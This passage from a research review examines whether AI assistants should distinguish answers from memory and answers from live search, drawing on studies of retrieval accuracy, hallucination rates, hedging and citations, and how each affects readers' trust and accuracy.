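*Mind or Machine?* suggests that an assistant's ready-made answers may not make this worse. In its first experiment, using a search engine raised people's opinion of their own mental abilities, but using a conversational agent didn't. In its second, an agent with human features may even have lowered that opinion compared with thinking alone. The paper suggests that a conversation makes it clearer that the knowledge belongs to someone or something else. The data went online in 2023, so the agents were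 probably much simpler than current assistants.

People can be too sure of an answer even when they know it isn't their own. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several participants called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text and got worse at spotting inaccuracies.

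### Does the shared tone hide the source?

None of these experiments compared answers from memory with answers from live sources. They show that style and conversation can make people believe an assistant more, but the claim that using the same tone for both kinds of answer does harm is still an inference.

Someone who thinks assistants should sound the same when answering from memory and from live sources could accept all of these results. They could argue that most of the problem comes from unwarranted confidence, which calibrated hedges could remove without revealing where the answer came from.

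Using the same tone for claims from memory and claims from a search would mislead readers if they guessed the source wrongly and relied on that guess. To test this, researchers could show readers real answers for which the source of each claim is on record, then ask where they think each claim came from and whether they would act on it. If readers often mistake memory for a search, and accept more wrong answers when they do, the shared tone is misleading them. If they can guess the source from the topic, as they might with opening hours, they lose less information from the shared tone than its critics fear.

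Using the same voice for both could also stop people from learning when to trust the assistant. Suppose a user checks ten answers, five from memory and five from live sources, and finds two errors, both in answers from memory. A user who knew which answers came from memory could begin to doubt those in particular. Otherwise, the user learns only that the assistant is wrong about a fifth of the time, and will probably trust its memory too much and its searches too little. Jones and colleagues' design could test this with an assistant that is usually right when it searches and often wrong when it doesn't. One group would hear a single voice, and the other would be told the source of each answer. Both would get feedback, and the researchers could see which group got better at accepting the right answers.

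## Are live sources more reliable than memory?

Readers benefit from trusting an assistant's searches over its memory only if the searches are right more often. If the two are equally accurate, a source mark can still help readers check a claim, but not decide which claims to doubt. Search seems to improve answers overall, though how much depends on the question, the page and the assistant.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

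The best-known comparison is old. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested ten models on about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a particular film, both from memory alone and with one retrieved paragraph of Wikipedia. The questions came from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and the paper measured each subject's fame by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

Models answered much more accurately from memory about famous subjects than obscure ones. The strongest model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, got about a third of all the questions right from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. A far smaller model got 16% of those, so size barely helped with obscure facts. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, but answering from memory was at least as accurate for famous ones.

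Here are GPT-3's results on all the questions, with and without the paragraph.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Giving GPT-3 a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 34% to 41%. But on 10% of the questions, the paragraph turned a right answer into a wrong one, usually because the search had found the wrong paragraph. Only 42% of the paragraphs contained the answer. The published breakdown implies that GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time when the paragraph contained the answer and about 10% of the time when it didn't. It would have got about 22% of that second group right from memory. A "from Wikipedia" label would not have shown readers whether the paragraph contained the answer.

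Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieving a paragraph only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. The best version reached 46.5%, about five points more than any method that treated every question alike. A subject's popularity is therefore some guide to which source to trust, and readers often have a rough idea of how well known it is.

In that comparison, GPT-3 read a single paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while current assistants can search several times and read whole pages. Recall from memory is also much better, although Calderon and colleagues found that it still fails most often on obscure facts. The old pattern probably still holds, with a considerably higher threshold for what counts as obscure.

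### How often models guess without search

The most useful figures on current models' memory come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the test, which covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions and no tool use, so the models answered without search.

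The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among responses that weren't fully right, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, a rate of 60% means that it answered 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declined or only partly answered 12. In that case, 18% of all its responses were wrong, not 60%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Around the end of October 2026, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

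A reader cares more about how often a model is right when it answers. Artificial Analysis doesn't list that figure, but it publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. Combining the net score with the other figures gives these rough estimates for two models.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
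| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it also guessed far more. If both assistants marked these answers "from memory", the marked answers would have a 7% chance of error in one and a 24% chance in the other. Someone who learned how far to trust the mark on Gemini would badly misjudge it on Claude. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google had released Carbon only to selected users, so most people couldn't have made that switch in October, but the problem applies to any two assistants that differ this much.

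These figures don't measure everyday accuracy, because the designers chose questions that were hard for leading models. The October 2026 version also dropped questions that had become too easy, which makes it difficult to follow a trend. On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer version, so it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have got worse. Models have clearly improved since the launch in November 2025, when all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

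The next step would be to give the same models the same questions with search on, but Artificial Analysis lists no such version of the test. Google's FACTS benchmark does cover search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, but advises caution about the exact rankings until researchers with no ties to an AI company have repeated the work.

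Search can't fully replace memory, because the model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard way of connecting models to software. A model that doesn't know that it stands for Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve pages about the wrong thing. A tendency to guess could do similar damage when an assistant decides for itself whether to search, because a model that doesn't notice a gap in its knowledge has less reason to look anything up.

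### Easy questions from memory, hard ones from search

Even if search improves every kind of answer, an assistant's live answers could be wrong more often than its answers from memory, because it uses the two sources for different questions. Claude, for example, searches mainly for things that may have changed, so it answers many of the easy questions from memory.

Here is an invented example.

| | Right if answered from memory | Right if the assistant searches | What the assistant does |
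|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 95 | 96 | Answers from memory |
| 100 hard questions | 40 | 80 | Searches |

Search doubles the number of hard questions answered correctly. But among the answers the user sees, 95% of those from memory are right, compared with 80% of live ones, so a mark that made the user trust live answers more would make their trust less accurate.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to turn search on should compare the two figures in each row, and search has the higher figure in both. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have should compare the 95 with the 80. Tests like the one by Mallen and colleagues put the same questions to both sources, so they help with the first decision. For the second, a company would have to measure how accurate its assistant's ordinary answers are from each source. The result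 could easily be reversed if the assistant relies on memory for obscure facts it should look up.

### Weak pages and unsupported statements

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) audited live answers on subjects where the web is especially unreliable. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, always with search on. Three of the phrasings were what a fact-checker would ask, and three were what a believer looking for confirmation would ask. They used existing credibility ratings for the cited sites and had a language model check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

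| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources with a credible rating | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Cited sources with a non-credible rating | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations with a disinformation source | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that the cited pages support | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |

Bad sources were rare, but they turned up in quite a few conversations because some assistants cite many pages. GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per conversation, while Perplexity averaged 6. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. When Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer rested on such sources.

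The user's phrasing made a small difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% when the user wanted to check a claim and 2.7% when the user wanted to confirm it. In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 spent extra time "thinking", 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But the system selected those conversations automatically, so they may have been about claims with better sources to begin with.

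The audit didn't check whether the answers were correct. An assistant may cite a propaganda site in order to refute it, and a statement may be true even if its cited pages don't support it. The checking software also looked at only the five most relevant 500-character passages for each statement, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the page. The bottom row is still a problem for source marks, because for between one in seven and one in four statements, a reader who opened the cited pages might not find what the assistant had attributed to them. Some of those statements presumably came from memory, which a later section covers.

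An assistant can also retrieve a good page and misread it. GPT-3 was wrong about 16% of the time even when the paragraph it was given contained the answer, although some of those errors may reflect marking that required an exact match. Current models should be much better at picking out a film's director, but similar names can still lead to errors, as with the chatbot described earlier that merged several employees into one person.

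### When a source contradicts what the model remembers

When a page contradicts a model's memory, the model should ideally consider how reliable the page is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news site gave a particular answer, and asked for the model's answer again. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so most of the claims were false. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from popular to little known.

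| First answer | What the model did next | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Gave it up | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Kept it | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |

Models that started with the right answer changed it more than a fifth of the time. GPT-5, the newest model, kept the highest share of its right answers, 92%, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

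The reliability of the site hardly mattered. When two sites made the same claim, whether true or false, models were swayed more by the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had slightly more influence. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. When asked to rate the sites, models gave ratings that agreed moderately well with independent ones, so ignorance about the sites doesn't fully explain the result. Asking for a rating first also made models weigh the sites a little better. The earlier finding that models respond to how authoritative a text appears may therefore be only slightly reassuring, because an unreliable site can look authoritative.

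These percentages don't measure the error rate of live answers, because real pages are right far more often than the claims in this experiment, and the models saw only a single sentence with no supporting evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether the wording explained the result by telling two smaller models that the claim came from a web search, but the models still paid little attention to reliability. A full search system might do better by leaving bad sites out of the results.

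Models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their memory was already most accurate. This seems to conflict with the older work on GPT-3, in which retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. The two results can both be true, because a model that knows nothing about a small museum gains a lot from a good page about it but is unlikely to notice when a page is wrong. Live sources are therefore most useful for obscure subjects, where the model is also least able to check them.

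The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users about three principles for handling such conflicts.

| A chatbot should | Agreed | Would trust it less if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| change its answer more for a more reliable source | 96% | 83% |
| change its answer more when that brings it closer to the truth | 93% | 88% |
| keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84% | 74% |

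It would be surprising if many people had disagreed. No assistant can directly follow the last two principles either, because it doesn't know in advance whether the page or its memory is right. It can weigh how reliable the source is, but the models barely did this.

The survey didn't ask whether users want to hear about conflicts between memory and a live source, which bears directly on source marks. An assistant could say, "The museum's website gives 5 pm, though I remember 6 pm." Mentioning the remembered time is mostly clutter here, because the opening hours have probably changed. It could be quite useful to mention a conflict over a founding date, since one of the two dates must be wrong.

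### Which source is safer for which question

| Type of question | Example | Safer source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and famous | The freezing point of water | Either | A search can bring in a bad or irrelevant page |
| Stable and obscure | The founding year of a small museum | Live, if the page has the answer | The page is about another museum with a similar name |
| Recent or changeable | The museum's hours this Sunday | Live | The page is out of date |
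| Disputed | A viral claim about the war in Ukraine | Neither alone; compare several credible pages | The search finds propaganda, or the model learned it in training |

The evidence for the first two rows comes largely from GPT-3, with some support from newer tests of recall. The third row needs little testing, because a model can't remember hours that changed after its training. The evidence is weakest for the fourth, because the audit found that live answers on disputed subjects draw on some bad pages but didn't compare those answers with answers from memory. People may not do much better by searching for themselves, since Yazan and colleagues found no link between opening more web pages and accuracy on questions where sources conflict.

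The table is a better guide than a blanket rule such as "live means reliable." In the test of GPT-3, only the live answer was right for 17% of the questions, and only the remembered answer was right for 10%. A reader who always sided with the live answer would therefore have been wrong on 37% of the questions where just one answer was right. That figure is surely different for current assistants, but it isn't obvious whether it is higher or lower, because both memory and search have improved.

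The rule would also treat News Pravda and a museum's own website as equally reliable, since both are live sources. A mark naming the site would at least let readers tell them apart, if they recognise the name.

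## Does hedging help people rely on the right answers?

Neither memory nor live sources are more reliable for every question, so an assistant might do better to say how sure it is of an answer than where the answer came from. The one-voice view depends on this approach, which works only if readers rely less on hedged answers and the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers. Most experiments with readers have tested only the first condition.

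### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick search wouldn't settle. Most participants saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had actually produced these answers in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw them almost unchanged. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). All participants could look things up.

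The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer.

| | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, mostly on questions that the AI got wrong. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be chance. Discernment rose from 21.5 points without hedges to 38 with first-person ones. But people who had no AI still did much better on the questions that it got wrong. (An AI that is right half the time is a low bar, and current assistants should clear it easily.)

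The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, hedging reduced the share who said they had based their final answer on the AI's from 73% to 57%, and raised the share who searched the internet themselves from 23% to 34%. People who check will usually keep a right answer and may catch a wrong one. Even random hedging can therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that it leads them to check and not just to doubt.

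People in the first-person group also seem to have taken more care with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did hedge, they were right 52.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because this breakdown was exploratory and the figures come from separate statistical models.

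Hedges also made people doubt right answers. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, but raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by only three or four points when the AI was right.

### What people thought the hedge meant

Participants also explained why they thought the system was sometimes unsure. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 attributed the uncertainty to a failure to answer the question. They thought the system couldn't find an answer, had found conflicting or unreliable ones, or couldn't understand what it had found.

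Many readers took "I'm not sure" to mean that the system had searched and the search had gone badly. That was a sensible guess about a search engine that showed links, but it would be wrong about an assistant that had answered from memory. The mistake might matter, because a reader who believes that a search has already failed may not bother to run one. An assistant could leave that impression if it hedges the museum's founding year without saying "I haven't looked this up."

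The wording affected these guesses. About 21% of people in the first-person group blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A few people suspected the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem thoughtful.

First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although their opinion of its trustworthiness hardly changed. Impersonal hedges caused no such drop. A company that chose between the two based on how many users came back would probably pick impersonal hedges, even though they helped less.

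### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's wording matches its confidence. They measured confidence using the model's internal probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

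Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations, but not the model's confidence, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. The table measures discrimination by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

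| | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance, even though the models had much better information. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy were also off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

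A second round of experiments varied the explanations' length and their wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right closely followed the wording and also rose with length. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for long explanations, typically about 60 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

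The researchers simulated matched wording by keeping only the ratings where the randomly assigned phrase happened to fit the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. But nobody used an assistant whose hedges were accurate throughout, so nobody could learn to rely on them, and the benefit might have grown with practice.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, even with matched wording. They usually had no better answer. Across these experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The medical experiment gave people links and let them search. That difference probably matters more than how well the hedges fitted, because people who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one.

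### Studies in which doubt didn't help

Nguyen and Do, in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that students in Hanoi did no better when an AI's wrong answer sounded hesitant. The students answered one reading-comprehension question with four options, and the AI always argued for the same wrong option. Of the 49 students who saw an assertive answer, 45% chose correctly and 35% picked the AI's option. Of the 30 who saw a hesitant answer, 30% chose correctly and 40% picked the AI's option.

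Neither difference is statistically reliable. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with anything from a 36-point fall in accuracy to a 7-point rise, so it is weak evidence that hedges do harm, but it is evidence against a large benefit. Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitant language can look like humility and make an AI more persuasive. The placement of the hedges may also matter. Nguyen and Do's hesitant answer mixed "perhaps" and "might" into an argument for the wrong option, while the medical answers put the doubt first, where it was hard to miss.

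The experiment also shows that an assertive wrong answer can change people's minds. In another group, 42 students chose an answer before seeing the assertive AI's and could then revise it. The share choosing the AI's wrong option rose from 40% to 64%. Because the AI was never right, the experiment couldn't measure whether students could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested on-screen confidence marks with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw doubtful words shaded red. The AI was again right half the time. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

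The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, and the diagram made them less likely to search the web or open the links. Spoken-style hedges had the opposite effect in the earlier medical study. Readers may take a detailed display as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did with high confidence. The scores may also be a cause. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods, which often give low uncertainty to wrong answers, and a reader who trusts such a score is worse off than one who ignores it.

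### One phrase, several meanings

A hedge also has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on trivia answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
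| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases at the two ends of the scale are clear, but those in the middle are hard to use. Few writers would expect "pretty confident" to persuade so many more people than "pretty sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 responses, and the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance.

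Readers disagree about how confident a phrase sounds, even when it is in front of them and they have time to think. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in each of 80 answers. People gave a range instead of one number, typically 22 to 29 percentage points wide. Japanese readers saw less confidence in strongly worded answers than other readers did, while Italian and Hindi readers saw more in the most doubtful ones.

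The study had only seven to ten readers per language, and an AI wrote each language's phrases separately, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Terranova and colleagues also excluded anyone whose ratings of very sure or very unsure phrases seemed wrong, which would hide some real disagreement. Still, an assistant that translates "I'm fairly sure it was 1887" word for word could easily sound surer in one language than in another. Models already adapt somewhat. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but sounded too sure of wrong answers in all five languages tested.

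### How well models place their hedges

Readers can learn to follow hedges only if the hedges track accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human ratings to turn a model's wording into a confidence score, then checked whether the scores matched the accuracy of the model's answers. They found that most models, including GPT-5, did poorly with ordinary prompts. Here are the AUCs for the smaller GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions, including PopQA, the set by Mallen and colleagues about famous and obscure subjects.

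| | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

On the last two sets, the model's ordinary wording was little better than chance at showing which answers were right. A plain instruction to hedge helped, but asking the same question several times and comparing the answers worked better, so the model had usable information about its own reliability that its wording didn't convey. SimpleQA looks better partly because the scoring counts "I don't know" as zero confidence, and the model presumably gives that answer often on such hard questions. When it did answer them, the confidence expressed in its wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 points, or 34 points with the instruction to hedge.

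A model's hedges could still be useful if it used each one consistently, even if readers had to learn what the model meant by them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

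GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within about 11 points on the same kind of question, but the error rose to 26 points on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, which made prediction easy and the choice of phrase uninformative. Once Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the ranking of phrases became much less stable for most of the models they report in detail. A reader is probably better off treating a model's hedge as a simple warning than weighing "probably" against "likely".

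This study compares hedges with a model's internal confidence, which can be consistently high even when the model is wrong. The best recent results on whether stated confidence matches accuracy come from numbers instead of words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

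| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for stating the average accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match or beat the human baseline, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. To account for this, the last column, which isn't in the paper, shows what each would have scored by stating their average accuracy on every question. The human tester's actual score was half their figure in that column, while Gemini's was a bit more than a quarter below its own. So the human tester seems to have been better at knowing which answers to doubt, though this was only one person, who had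 internet access. Newer models have since replaced both of the leading models.

Stated percentages are not always a better guide than hedges. On NQ-Open and PopQA, GPT-5 mini's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better than its hedges did, but were further from its accuracy on average. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of four methods, the model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, with hedges in between.

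### The limit on any hedge

How well a model can place its hedges is limited by how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of this ability and finds AUCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard over half of its right answers to lower its error rate to 5%.

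The same calculation applies to a model that hedges its doubtful answers instead of discarding them. Suppose it gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the target is for 95% of its unhedged answers to be right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 37 | 2 | 95% |
| Hedged answers | 38 | 23 | 62% |

Of the 61 hedged answers, 38 are right and 23 are wrong. A reader who rejected all of them would lose the 38 right answers, while a reader who ignored the hedges would accept all 25 of the assistant's mistakes. The hedges are useful to someone who will check all 61 answers, but that is a lot of work for facts like a museum's opening hours. Readers would have fewer answers to check if the assistant separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately, or if it ran a search whenever it was about to hedge a fact that it could look up.

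Training can bring a model's words closer to its internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to put a confidence score on each sentence. The model earns a reward when the score matches how consistently it gives the same answer, and a larger one when it also correctly predicts how close the match will be. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the scores. The method improved on standard training by up to 63% without reducing the models' accuracy.

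None of these studies measured hedges separately for answers from memory and answers from a search, which a test of the one-voice view would require. A model's hedges could be a fairly good guide to the reliability of its memory but a poor guide to the reliability of a web page.

### After a confident mistake

Hedging a wrong answer also protects people's trust in later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI was right. Each person saw 60 made-up questions with the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and learned the correct answer after each bet. For most questions, the percentages were a good guide. But one group saw five wrong answers in a row, starting at question 11, with confidence between 70% and 100%.

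After those five errors, the group bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that had seen only accurate percentages. In a follow-up, people who had seen five confident errors were almost back to normal at judging the AI by the last third of the session (90% against 92%), but they still bet less. A single confident error had no reliable effect on how much people bet.

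Needless doubt reduced earnings nearly as much as confident errors did. Another group saw five right answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. Their trust fell less than that of the group shown confident errors, but they later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for people who saw no misleading percentages. An assistant that hedges everything to protect its reputation would therefore also leave its users worse off.

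These people found out after every question whether the AI had been right, which rarely happens with a chatbot. Jones and colleagues found that without this feedback, an assistant can be wrong four times in a row and stay just as persuasive. A user who catches a confident error in an answer from memory may also trust answers from live sources less if they have the same tone.

### Hedging aloud

Voice assistants can also hedge through their delivery, because listeners judge certainty by how a sentence sounds. For *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Brennan and Williams played people recorded answers to general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer when they heard a longer pause, an "um" or a rising pitch.

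Synthetic voices can produce the same impression. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland and colleagues (2022) varied the speed, pitch and use of "uh" in computer-generated speech. The voice sounded most confident when it was fast and low with no "uh", and least confident when it was slow and high with an "uh" mid-sentence. The "uh" had the strongest effect. A voice assistant that reads every answer at the same brisk pace therefore sounds confident in its delivery as well as its wording.

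Pauses are a particular problem for live answers because a search takes time, while an answer from memory can begin almost at once. If listeners treat an assistant's silence as they treat a person's, the museum's closing time, which the assistant has just looked up, will sound less certain than the founding year, which it only partly remembers. Saying "I'm checking the museum's website" during the wait would explain the pause and name the source.

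It is less clear how much a spoken "according to the museum's website" changes what people believe. In Mahr and Csibra's written scenes, "Somebody told me" lowered belief a lot and "I saw" barely raised it, so a spoken attribution might do little for a claim that listeners would have accepted anyway. Listeners also can't open the page or look back at its name, so they have to remember it to check later. A short "I'm not sure" at the start of the sentence probably helps the cook with wet hands more, as long as the assistant says it about the answers that need it.

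## Do citations inform readers or only reassure them?

Most assistants already use citations to mark sources, so experiments with citations are the best available test of how readers respond to information about where an answer came from. Citations inform readers if they help them accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones, but only reassure them if the presence of a link increases trust regardless of what it links to. Researchers have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether readers see the evidence.

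### Trust in answers with references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine searches, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but one group saw it plain while others saw it with clickable references, coloured highlights or another addition. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer and how willing they were to share it with a friend, both on seven-point scales.

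| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References, compared with plain text | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad reference, compared with all valid | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlights, compared with plain text | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlights only, compared with orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |

References had a very small effect on trust, raising it by about 1.5% of the length of the scale. In a stricter analysis that reshuffled people between groups, the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Another group saw a made-up percentage of users who had found such answers helpful. Trust differed by 0.21 points between people shown a high percentage and those shown a low one, more than twice the effect of references.

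Bad references made no reliable difference to people's trust in an answer, which Li and Aral consider perhaps their most striking result. But they tested only a mild change, replacing one reference in each answer and leaving any others alone. In five of the seven answers used for this comparison, the replacement was an invalid or broken link, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. The answer's text stayed the same, so someone who trusted it despite a dead link wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The result shows that people rarely notice one bad link, but not that they would trust an answer whose references were all invented.

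Green highlights marked statements for which Google had probably found similar content online, and orange highlights marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral conclude that highlights lowered trust even when they included green, but the figures in their supplement suggest otherwise. If people saw orange alone on about half of the questions, those figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and that the two colours together hardly changed it. No group saw green alone.

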